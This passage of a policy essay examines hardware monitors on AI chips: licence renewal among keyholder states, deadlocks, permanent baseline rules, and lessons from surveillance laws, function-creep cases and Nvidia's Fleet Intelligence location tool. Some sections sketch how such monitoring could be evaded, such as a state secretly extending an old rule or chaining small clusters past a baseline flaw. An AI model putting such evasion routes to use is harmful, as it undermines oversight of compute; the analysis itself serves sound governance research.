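These figures assume that the states get one attempt at each renewal. If they started early enough to make two independent attempts at each, the chance that all 20 renewals succeed under the five-signature rule would be 98.7%. A second attempt helps if the first failed because of a broken signing device, but not if three states are refusing on purpose.

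Requiring fewer signatures for renewal makes an accidental shutdown less likely, but it also lets a smaller group of states extend old rules. If three signatures are enough, three states can keep extending a loose rule after the other four want it to expire. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which all the keyholders sign a stricter rule and one of them secretly signs an extension of the old rule for some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a stricter rule exists.

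Attestation would reveal the old rule on any chip that responds to inspectors' checks, but the state could claim that the missing chips were lost in transit. Another remedy is to design the signature-counting devices described earlier so that they cannot sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of such a device to further research.

### Who gains from a deadlock

Who benefits from a deadlock among the keyholders depends on what the chip does when its time runs out. If only the monitoring stops, a deadlock favours anyone who wants to escape the cap. A state planning a forbidden run would need only two others to join it in refusing, and its chips would keep working. Owners who distrust the keyholders also gain, since the keyholders can't prolong the monitoring by doing nothing. States that kept to the cap because they could check on their rivals are worse off.

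If the chip stops, a deadlock does the most harm to whoever depends most on AI chips. A state with few chips would lose little by refusing to sign, and could demand concessions from a state with many. In Aarne and Petrie's example, one state secretly frees its own chips. That state would gain even more, because it could shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign.

Some people would want the chips to stop working if their licences were not renewed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licence renewal as a "pause button" that governments could use after the hardware has been sold. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar argument, that AI development with worldwide consequences should need the consent of every major party. They think such a veto would be most feasible if it covered only chips for research and development, while chips that serve users could keep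 working under permanent basic rules.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest a milder form of "chip off", in which a chip without a licence could run at reduced capacity. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic because it would disrupt other work on the same system, and favours slowing chips by degrees. A slowdown would also make refusing to sign less useful for extortion, if the slowed chips could still run hospitals' or banks' systems.

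If a monitoring capability is meant to be dormant by default, switching it off at expiry is the more natural outcome because that restores its original state, whereas a chip that needs regular permission was never fully dormant.

States could also avoid shared renewals. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period and can't release them early. Two rivals could make matching commitments and promise to renew them well before they end. If the commitments lasted a year and had to be renewed three months early, a state that didn't renew would give its rival three months' warning. Each state could leave when its own commitment ended, but it couldn't stop the other's chips by refusing to sign.

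### A fallback that nobody can repair

The permanent basic rules in these proposals, which Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset, would limit the damage from an expired licence. Even without a licence, an owner could use small clusters or run programs that the authorities had signed as safe. If the signed programs included the most popular AI models, many data centres that only answer users' queries would need no licence, and only developers would have to apply for one.

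The baseline protects owners only if the keyholders can't remove it, which also means they can't correct it. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside, because nobody could patch a security flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation. Suppose the baseline allows clusters of up to 64 chips, and someone finds a way to join many such clusters without the chips detecting it. The states could publish a fix, but owners exploiting the flaw would have no reason to install it, so the flaw could remain useful for as long as the chips did.

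Permanently approving an AI model carries a similar risk, since people may discover how to misuse the model long after its release. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should allow, because a baseline that allows too much undermines the rules it stands in for, while one that allows very little hardly protects anyone.

A ratchet, which can only loosen the rules, has the same weakness. Aarne and Petrie note that if the original firmware fails to block something it should, nobody can make owners fix it. Better training methods could also make computations below the original limit dangerous, and the keyholders couldn't lower the limit. The keyholders might have some indirect influence, because newer chips could be designed not to share advanced models with any chip that can't attest to a recent update, but this would only affect owners who want those models.

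Even an expiry date can be hard to make permanent. If keyholders can choose the lifetime of each file they sign, they could choose 50 years. Engineers could put a maximum lifetime in memory that can't be rewritten, but then nobody could correct a badly chosen maximum.

### Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act

Legislatures face no such technical limit and can renew a power for as long as they like. The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date. One of those two was Section 215, which let the FBI obtain court orders for business records and other items in terrorism and intelligence investigations.

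Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 without changing it. Since 2006, the National Security Agency had been using it to collect records of a large share of phone calls in the United States. The records showed who called whom and for how long, but not what they said. The public, and apparently many members of Congress, learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in June 2013. The 2010 and 2011 renewals are evidence that a review date does little good when the reviewers don't know how officials are using the power.

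The next deadline had a larger effect. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the bulk collection. The section lapsed on 1 June, and the next day Congress revived it with a ban on bulk collection that took effect after six months. From then on, the phone companies kept the records and the agency had to request specific ones. The expiry date gave Congress a reason to act, but the leak and the court ruling probably influenced its decision more.

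Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020, and Congress has not renewed it. Officials could still use it for investigations that had begun before that date. For new ones, the law went back to its wording from before the PATRIOT Act, which covered fewer kinds of records, such as those of hotels and car rental firms. Congress could amend this fallback at any time. The agency had shut down the replacement phone-records programme before the lapse, so the expiry date did not end it.

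### Section 702 after its 2026 deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies make communications companies hand over the messages and calls of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports a government estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. Agencies also collect the communications of Americans in contact with those targets and can search them later. Congress enacted the section in 2008 with an automatic repeal date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

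The 2024 renewal added limits to the power but also expanded it. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches about Americans into law. The FBI reported that such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center for Justice, warned that the true number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches. But the renewal also greatly increased the range of companies that the government could compel to help. According to JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024), it also extended the definition of foreign intelligence to cover trade in certain drugs.

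The next deadline was 20 April 2026. After a proposed five-year extension failed, Congress extended the deadline by ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). It later extended the deadline again, to 12 June. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew Section 702 until 2029, in a bill that also banned the central bank from issuing a digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

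A last attempt at a temporary extension of Section 702 failed in the House by 198 votes to 218, and the provision expired on 12 June. Many members had long wanted a warrant requirement for searches about Americans, but AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) attributes the final deadlock to Democrats' objections to Bill Pulte, President Trump's choice for acting intelligence director.

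The surveillance continued because transition rules keep existing court authorisations and orders to companies valid until their own expiry dates (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so the Brennan Center calculated that the agencies could continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law lapsed. Companies kept their protection from lawsuits, and the court could still hold them in contempt if they refused to help.

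Before the lapse, some phone companies had said they might stop taking part. But Banner and Backbone reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the number of communications collected had not fallen substantially. He still wanted a prompt renewal so that companies would not begin to refuse. In June, two senior senators had asked the administration to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill any gap.

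Supporters of renewal then turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that they hoped to act although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to include renewal in the bill.

The long transition made the missed deadline less disruptive, but it also reduced the pressure to reach an agreement. By contrast, if AI chips had run on an operating licence that expired on 12 June unless Congress voted to renew it, a dispute over an intelligence appointment could have shut them down.

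### How often renewal fails

Congress has faced at least 18 expiry dates for these two sections, including those it created by granting short extensions. The outcomes up to early December 2026 were as follows.

| What happened at the deadline | Section 215 | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of less than a year | 5 | At least 4 |
| Longer renewal without major changes | 2 | 1 |
| Longer renewal with amendments | 1 | 2 |
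| Lapse of a day, then revival with amendments | 1 | 0 |
| Lapse without renewal so far | 1 | 1 |

Congress met 15 of the 18 deadlines, or 83%. If the states in the running example did no better, their chance of completing 20 renewals in a row would be about 3% instead of 59%. The comparison is rough because the sample is small and covers one legislature rather than seven governments. Members of Congress may also have let deadlines pass more readily because they knew existing investigations or orders would continue. Still, a 97.4% success rate per renewal looks optimistic for a contested power.

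Other countries' temporary counter-terrorism laws have also tended to last. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, and Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it after 2000. In 2003, Australia gave its domestic intelligence agency special powers to question and detain people. The powers were due to expire after three years, but in 2006 Australia renewed them for ten years. Legal scholars have mostly studied expiry clauses through national histories, such as Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams (2012) on Australia. These histories show how renewals happen, but they don't reliably establish how often such laws lapse overall.

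Canada let two counter-terrorism powers lapse in 2007. After the 2001 attacks, it had allowed police to arrest people to prevent a terrorist act, and judges to compel witnesses to answer questions during an investigation. Both powers were due to expire after five years unless Parliament extended them. The House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending the powers, which the authorities had hardly used. Parliament brought both back in 2013.

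## Whether unused monitoring powers stay unused

Canadian police hardly used their two temporary powers in the five years they had them. The owners of AI chips would need such restraint to last as long as their chips. A government that promises to leave a monitor off, or to use it for only one purpose, may later find other uses for it. Many critics of surveillance expect this kind of surveillance creep.

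### What surveillance creep means

The sociologist Marx (1989) warned of "surveillance creep" in *Now the Techno-Snoopers Want to Get Into Our Genes* and stressed that it happens silently. In his examples, bank tellers had to take drug tests once reserved for workers at nuclear plants, and the FBI's criminal records, created to fight crime, were mostly used to check job applicants. He thought DNA records could spread in the same way, from violent criminals to everyone who came into contact with the police and finally to the whole population. Nelkin and Andrews (1999) later applied the term to DNA identification in *DNA identification and surveillance creep*.

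Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep", but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each step is hard to notice, but together the steps produce a different system, which people might have rejected if someone had proposed it openly. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, criticises definitions like this for treating creep as an exception. It argues that algorithmic systems are built to take on new functions, so people should expect creep.

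By these definitions, it isn't creep if the seven states in the running example activate their chips' counting rule under the agreed conditions, however much the owners dislike it. It would be creep if the states later used the counts to work out a company's business plans, or added a rule that looked for critics of the government. Dormancy makes activation easier to notice, because enough states have to sign it, but doesn't make those later steps any more visible.

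### The argument for expecting it

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom claims that any surveillance infrastructure that exists will be abused. That is too strong, as some of the cases below show, but there is a more careful argument with four premises:

1. Building a monitoring capability pays most of the cost of using it, so people will later want it for purposes that would not have justified building it.
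2. Sooner or later, a crisis supplies such a purpose.
3. Whoever holds the capability can turn it to the new purpose without anyone else's consent.
4. Each extension makes the next one seem normal.

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), offers a way to test these premises. It defines a slippery slope as any situation in which one decision materially raises the chance that other people will later make a second decision, which you oppose. The test is whether voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw a line between the two decisions, not whether someone could. The premises about cost, crises and normality are therefore causal claims, and supporting them requires evidence that the extension would have been less likely without the original system. The premise about acting alone concerns a particular design, so it can be true of one monitor and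 false of another.

Volokh illustrates the effect of cost with a proposal for street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters oppose cameras, 20% want them without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want them with both. Suppose also that 30% of the people in each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A proposal for plain cameras passes with 56% of the vote, while one for the full system would get only 42%. Once the cameras are up, their cost is no longer an objection, and 60% support adding face recognition. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they like least, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

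The same thing could happen with AI chips. Suppose five of the seven states would like the chips to report who trains models on biological data, but two of the five would not pay for special hardware to do it. Only three states would then support the rule, too few for it to pass. But if the chips already contain monitors for the training cap, the new rule needs only a software update, so all five states sign and it passes under the same signature threshold.

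Volokh suggests that a government could prevent this by deliberately making the second step expensive, for example by buying cameras that don't work with face recognition. A flexHEG makes that step easy, because its processor can run any program the keyholders sign. A fixed circuit that could only count operations would be less useful if the agreement changed, but much harder to repurpose. Aarne and Petrie want states to register AI chips that lack a flexHEG, including fairly weak ones, partly because a registry would make it easier to extend oversight to those chips later.

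Denmark's DNA database shows that a monitoring power can expand when one party can act alone. Bøge and Lauritsen's *Reassembling surveillance creep* describes how the database began in 2000 for investigating serious crimes such as murder, sexual assault and arson. Police could not register burglars in it. But officers on Bornholm noticed that the law let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene, and a new laboratory technique could extract DNA from the cigarette butts and bottles that burglars left behind. In early 2001, they matched one man to four stored profiles, and he eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other police districts copied the method. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglaries greatly outnumbered all the others in the database, and in 2005 parliament agreed to let police register burglars too.

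The DNA database spread quickly on Bornholm without a national crisis, because the local police had a burglary problem and a loophole, and could act alone. Linking the database to those of other European countries went much more slowly because many parties had to cooperate. The deadline was August 2011, but five years later Denmark was still not fully connected. Some countries had no database or no parliamentary majority for one, their DNA profiles only partly overlapped, and much of their software was incompatible.

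Sweden provides better evidence on the effects of crises and precedents. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), by the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, describes a law from the early 1970s that allowed preventive wiretaps on suspected foreign terrorists whom Sweden could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, one official inquiry refused to extend the law to Swedish citizens, and another rejected wider preventive surveillance in 1989. In 2007, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the bombings in Madrid and London, Sweden gave its security service wider powers of preventive surveillance, and the government cited the old law as a precedent for the new one.

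This supports the claim that an earlier power makes a later one easier to defend. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh suggests that this happens because people tend to assume an existing rule is justified. But the Swedish government had the precedent for more than 30 years before using it this way, and most Western states expanded surveillance after 2001 without it. The attacks may have been the main cause, and the old law may have served mostly as an argument.

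Naarttijärvi also describes safeguards weakening while the official purpose stayed much the same. In 2008, after a public outcry, Sweden kept its police from directing the interception of data in fibre-optic cables. In 2013, it gave the national police and the security service that power, but barred them from receiving intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019, it replaced that bar with weaker limits because the government found it impractical. An AI agreement could weaken similarly if the states kept enforcing the training cap as the only purpose of monitoring but gradually relaxed the limits on how many questions verifiers could ask and who could see the answers.

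### How the flexHEG designers reply

Aarne and Petrie offer several replies to the fear of abuse. The most important is that the owner has the right to refuse a demand, for example an illegal one. This right is meant to limit flexHEGs to "deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance".

But they also expect owners to face sanctions or a ban on buying more chips if they refuse the checks that an agreement depends on. The right to refuse can therefore protect owners only against other demands. Refusing those demands may still look like a sign of guilt, as Baker and colleagues warned, and how suspicious it looks depends on how many honest owners also refuse.

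Suppose 1,000 owners receive a demand for proof, and ten of them have something to hide and refuse. If 10% of the 990 honest owners also refuse, on principle or to protect trade secrets, only about 9% of the 109 refusals come from guilty owners, so an honest owner can refuse without attracting much suspicion. If pressure from governments and customers reduces the honest refusals to 1%, about half of those who refuse are guilty, and the honest owners still refusing have a stronger reason to give in. If only one honest owner holds out, ten of the 11 refusals come from guilty owners.

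Minimal disclosure may bring unused monitoring powers into use sooner, because refusing looks more suspicious when the method protects secrets better. An owner has a good reason to refuse to hand over training data, but will find it harder to explain refusing to reveal only that a figure is "below the limit".

An agreement could list the questions that verifiers may ask and forbid any penalty for refusing to answer others. This would help against open punishment, but a government could still deny an export licence without admitting why. Chips that can be used to answer only the listed questions would be safer, because nobody could infer guilt from an owner's failure to answer a question that the chip doesn't support. FlexHEG owners wouldn't have this excuse, since they could always install a new rule that lets them answer other questions.

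Aarne and Petrie's second reply is that if an agreement uses the chips to enforce common rules, changing those rules would very likely need the consent of several states. If the chips only verify, a single government could order the companies on its territory to install a new check and report the result. Aarne and Petrie concede that flexHEGs could make some reporting requirements easier to impose because the means of checking them would already exist.

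Shared consent also does more to protect governments from each other than to protect other people. All seven states might sign a rule for reporting any model trained on leaked government documents, and the journalists and researchers it would affect hold no keys with which to block it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states limit the agreement to genuine threats to international security and write protections into national laws or even constitutions. Such protections may also make the agreement easier to accept, since Volokh argues that people may reject a useful first step because they fear the second, and that a legal barrier to the second can make them more willing to accept the first.

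They also argue that a state intent on surveillance can already conduct it with ordinary information technology. This is largely true of a powerful state watching its own citizens. But by Volokh's test, it matters whether the monitors make surveillance *more* likely, and they might for governments that want it only if it is cheap. The reply is also in tension with the case for building flexHEGs, because states would not need the hardware if other methods could show what happens inside a rival's data centre just as well.

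Aarne and Petrie would put flexHEGs only on specialised AI chips, not on people's phones and computers. They think even powerful gaming chips could probably be exempt. They consider adding some version of the device to gaming chips if small amounts of computing power turned out to be very dangerous, but expect the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. The restriction would keep the monitors out of people's homes, but would give less protection to what people type into AI services, because those messages pass through chips in data centres.

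### Singapore, Athens and the American wiretap systems

TraceTogether was Singapore's app and wearable token for tracing contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) told parliament that the system recorded close contacts but not locations, encrypted the data on the user's device and deleted them after 25 days. According to a speech published by the opposition Workers' Party (2021), several ministers had promised since at least mid-2020 that the data would be used only to trace Covid-19 contacts.

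*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (Tan, 2021) disclosed on 4 January 2021 that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code already let them order anyone to produce data, so they did not need a new power. Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of digital government, said he had forgotten about the code when he gave his assurances. The South China Morning Post reported that police had used the data in one investigation so far, into a murder.

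The government admitted its error within days, in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) from MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry. In February, parliament restricted the use of personal contact-tracing data to contact tracing and investigations of seven categories of serious offence (Smart Nation, *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act on Use of Personal*). The public outcry therefore narrowed the police power but did not remove it. When Singapore shut the system down in 2023, it deleted the identifiable data except for the data in the murder case.

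TraceTogether is also a test of how free people are to refuse monitoring. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Singh (2021) recalled that the government had linked the next stage of reopening to a sign-up rate of at least 70%. Sign-ups were around 50% about two weeks before they reportedly reached 70% on 21 December 2020. The government was handing out tokens at the time, so pressure was not the only cause of the rise. From May 2021, people needed the app or token to enter many public places. They had signed up before they knew about police access, and by the time they knew, it had become hard to refuse.

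The Athens telephone case is closer to a dormant monitor. Ericsson's software for lawful wiretapping had one part that copied calls and a separate management program that selected which calls to copy and recorded the authorised wiretaps. A 2003 upgrade installed the copying part on the Ericsson exchanges in Vodafone's Greek network, but Vodafone had not bought the management program, so the function went unused.

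In 2004, unknown intruders installed hidden software that switched the function on. They tapped more than 100 phones, including those of Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and several ministers, and sent copies of the calls to prepaid mobile phones. Staff lacked the management program that would have let them compare active wiretaps with authorised ones, and the intruders' software hid the taps from the exchange's ordinary records. The operation was discovered only because an update by the intruders in January 2005 interfered with text messages, and Ericsson investigated the fault.

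The Greek case was a false activation rather than surveillance creep, because no Greek authority had extended the function to a new purpose. It suggests that designers of AI chips should not ship a monitor without a log that records who switched it on. The log may need to work even before anyone plans to use the monitor. It would record attempts to activate the monitor and nothing about the owner's work.

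A 1994 law requires American phone companies to be able to intercept calls for the authorities. It also requires interception inside their premises to have both lawful authorisation and an employee's active involvement, which is in effect a simple two-party rule. In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several companies' networks and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

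The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court-ordered requests. Their statement doesn't establish that the hackers used the wiretap systems to listen to calls, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole intrusion to those systems. But the systems put valuable information in one place, including clues about whom the US authorities were watching. The rule requiring an employee's involvement didn't protect that information from hackers who bypassed the employees.

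### Phones, lorries and a serial number

Apple and Google released their own contact-tracing system, Exposure Notification, in May 2020. Phones exchanged random identifiers by Bluetooth, and each phone changed its own identifier every 10 to 20 minutes. Each phone kept the identifiers it received for 14 days. If a user tested positive and agreed to share their keys, other phones downloaded the keys and checked for matches themselves. Police who seized a phone could not have linked the identifiers stored on it to people without keys from those people's phones.

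The companies allowed only public health authorities to build apps on the system, and barred those apps from collecting location data. They kept their restrictions under pressure, and even states as powerful as Britain and France could not change the system without their consent. France asked Apple to relax its limits on Bluetooth for an app with a central database, and Apple refused. In April 2021, the companies blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to upload a list of places they had visited.

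The system also had failures. In 2021, researchers found that Android phones wrote the identifiers to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read. That June, people in Massachusetts discovered that the state's app had appeared on their Android phones without their asking. Google said the function stayed off until the user turned it on, but many users were angry to find it there at all. Chip owners might react the same way to a dormant monitor that arrived in a routine update.

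Refusing Exposure Notification was easier than refusing TraceTogether, partly because refusal was harder to see. Neither the companies nor the health authorities published a list of users, and shops generally didn't ask whether people had switched it on. AI companies could not refuse so quietly, because people would notice if a large data centre failed to report.

Germany's lorry toll shows that the law can sometimes stop police from using data that already exist. Since 2005, the system has recorded which lorries use toll roads, where and when. After a local court let investigators have toll data in a theft case, parliament added an explicit ban on passing on, using or seizing the data under any other law. From late 2005, Interior Minister Wolfgang Schäuble pressed for access in cases of serious crime, but the ban stayed, and a regional court in Magdeburg upheld it in 2006.

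The ban has hampered police. After a jogger was murdered in the German town of Endingen in 2016, investigators traced the killer, a lorry driver, with the help of Austrian toll records. Politicians again called for access to the German data, but the ban stayed in place. The toll itself spread to lighter lorries and more roads, so the system monitored more people even though its purpose did not change. Drivers at least knew about this expansion, because they had to pay, but someone who counts any growth as creep would still call it a failure.

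In both the German and Singaporean cases, a state system held records that could help solve a murder, and officials wanted to use them. Germany had a law that specifically blocked the police, while Singapore had only ministers' promises and a general law that overrode them. The comparison suggests that AI agreements should explicitly override general powers to demand data, since a promise about one system's purpose can fail without anyone meaning to break it. It doesn't prove that the wording of the law was decisive, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

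In January 1999, Intel announced that each Pentium III processor would carry a unique serial number that software could read, intended for online commerce and tracking company computers. Privacy groups called for a boycott within days, and Intel agreed to supply software that would leave the number switched off by default. Intel said that switching it back on would take a restart, which a user would notice. Around the time the chip went on sale, the German magazine *c't* showed that a program could switch the number back on without the user's knowledge.

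In 2000, Intel said it would leave the number identifying each chip out of its next generation of processors. Customers could buy from AMD instead, and few websites used the number, so Intel lost little by giving it up. Buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives, and would have none if governments required a monitor on every such chip. Intel later put a similar number in its server processors, readable only by privileged software, and attestation now relies on a unique key in each chip. Identification of individual chips therefore returned, with much less public attention, for customers who wanted it.

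| Case | Who controlled activation | Whether data already existed | What allowed or stopped the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Users at first; police could demand the data | Yes, up to 25 days on each device | A general police power allowed it; a later law narrowed it |
| Athens | Vodafone in principle, intruders in practice | No, the intruders copied live calls | Interception software without its management program |
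| Salt Typhoon | Phone companies, with lawful authorisation | Yes, call records and wiretap requests | Hackers bypassed the companies' controls |
| Exposure Notification | Phone owners, on terms set by Apple and Google | Random identifiers, for 14 days | The companies refused wider uses |
| German lorry toll | Collection was automatic; parliament controlled access | Yes | An explicit ban on any other use |
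| Pentium III | The owner, though software could override this | A fixed number, but no record of activity | A boycott, and little demand for the number |

The table also counts against the premise that a holder who can act alone will extend the system, because the holder must also want to. Intel could have kept its processor serial number, and Apple and Google could have rewritten their terms. But all three risked losing customers, and Apple and Google had made privacy a selling point.

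### Why six cases cannot give a rate

Three of these six systems stayed within their limits, but that doesn't mean about half of all monitoring systems do. The cases were chosen because they are well known and instructive, so the even split may reflect only how they were selected. The Swedish and Danish cases came from scholars who were studying creep, so they are not a random sample either.

Newspapers rarely report that a monitoring system has stayed within its original purpose. Suppose there are 200 systems, of which 20 spread beyond their purpose. If the public hears about 80% of the systems that spread but only 5% of those that didn't, it will know of 16 that spread and nine that didn't. The systems that spread would then make up 64% of the known cases but only 10% of all systems. Marx wrote in 1989 that restraint was the exception. As an example of restraint, he gave the FBI's domestic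 security investigations, which fell from thousands to fewer than 50 a year after the scandals of the 1970s. He may have been right, but memorable examples can't show how rare restraint is.

Hidden misuse biases the count the other way. If the intruders in Athens had tested their update more carefully, Vodafone's exchanges might look like a case where a dormant function stayed dormant. How long each system lasted also matters. Exposure Notification was in wide use for only about three years, while the German ban has held for about two decades. If the chance of an extension were 3% a year, a system would have a 91% chance of lasting three years without one, but a 54% chance of lasting 20.

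Volokh calls for historical research on slippery slopes, including case studies of extensions that seemed plausible but never happened. A fair test would start with a complete list of the monitoring functions that were dormant in some past year, such as the unused interception software in every country's telephone exchanges, and trace whether each was later activated. Phone companies and governments have most of the necessary records, and both have reasons to keep them secret.

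## Nvidia's chip-location tool: from optional to required

In a more recent case, Nvidia presented software in December 2025 that can show where its data-centre chips are, and let customers decide whether to install it. On 30 November 2026, it said that one group of customers would have to use it. The software was optional rather than dormant, because no procedure set in advance could switch it on against an owner's wishes. The case still gives some idea of how long a monitoring feature stays voluntary when one company controls it.

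### Questions from Beijing

Members of the US Congress were asking for such a tool before Nvidia announced one. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, was planning a bill that would make AI chips reveal their location and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven other House members from both parties introduced on 15 May, kept only the location requirement. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would require chipmakers to include location-verification technology in their chips before exporting them.

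On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that built-in kill switches would be a gift to hackers, and cited the failure of the Clipper chip. He rejected a comparison with phone-finding features because those are optional software under the user's control.

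The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and China had a commercial interest in steering buyers towards its own chips, so the inquiry is weak evidence that the H20 had one. It is better evidence that a proposal to track chips may make a government distrust foreign chips before any tracking exists. Reber's distinction was fair in 2025, but it applied to tracking software only while the software was optional.

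### What Fleet Intelligence collects

By December 2025, Nvidia had been demonstrating its location software privately for some months, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. The company said that customers would install the software themselves and that its GPUs had no "kill switch" with which Nvidia or anyone else could disable them remotely. That described the chips as they were then, but Nvidia could presumably add functions to them by signing new firmware, as discussed earlier.

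The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. According to Nvidia, a data centre operator installs an agent, a small program, on each server. The agent records how much power each chip draws, how hot and how busy it is, how well its memory and network links are working, and any errors. It sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can view them on a dashboard and set up alerts. Nvidia also gathers anonymous fault data from all users to predict failures.

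The agent can read a machine's state but cannot change its settings or disable a chip. Its source code is public, and operators can save a sample of its output to see what it would send. This is good evidence about the agent, but it doesn't let operators check what Nvidia does with the data.

Nvidia has published much less about how the tool determines location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that it combines readings from the chips with measurements of network delay, the method described earlier. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool can pinpoint each GPU, while Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says only that it could indicate the country. Country-level precision is more plausible if the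 tool relies on network delay alone, and it might be enough for an export audit.

The tool also runs attestation every day, or whenever the operator asks, to check that the chips are what they appear to be. A server full of fake chips should fail, and so should a genuine chip with altered firmware. Attestation alone does not establish where a chip is.

Nvidia makes the chip, supplies the reference values and acts as the verifier. That may be acceptable for an American export audit, because the auditors can punish Nvidia if it misleads them. An agreement between the United States and China would need a different arrangement, because under this one China would have to trust an American company about both the chips and the checks.

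Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of data-centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so the tool can monitor it but can't confirm that it is genuine. The tool doesn't support older chips. Much of the known smuggling involved older models. Tom's Hardware describes an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS, which traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia hardware through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. The shipments contained A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips, of which only the H100 belongs to a supported generation.

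The tool also collects far more data than an export audit requires, which is one line per chip identifying the chip and the country it is in. The tool's readings of power and use could reveal when a customer is training a large model, since software has already recognised training from such data in tests. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machines, which presumably excludes the customer's files and models. But if a government later wanted to know who was training what, many of the readings it needed would already be in Nvidia's cloud.

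### From partner status to a general rule

While the tool was optional, it could do little against smuggling. As Jacobs points out, an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. Nvidia also did not automatically receive location data from every customer that installed it.

Pressure on the company grew during 2026. Prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion in Nvidia-powered servers to China. American and Singaporean authorities were already investigating suspected diversion by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that C4ADS linked to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In early October, Nvidia still described the diversion found by authorities and journalists as insignificant, according to Infobae. By 3 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was telling a Senate committee that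 he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

In early November, Nvidia reportedly made enrolment in Fleet Intelligence a requirement for the first time. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment remained voluntary elsewhere. Tom's Hardware, relying on a Bloomberg report with unnamed sources, added that Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

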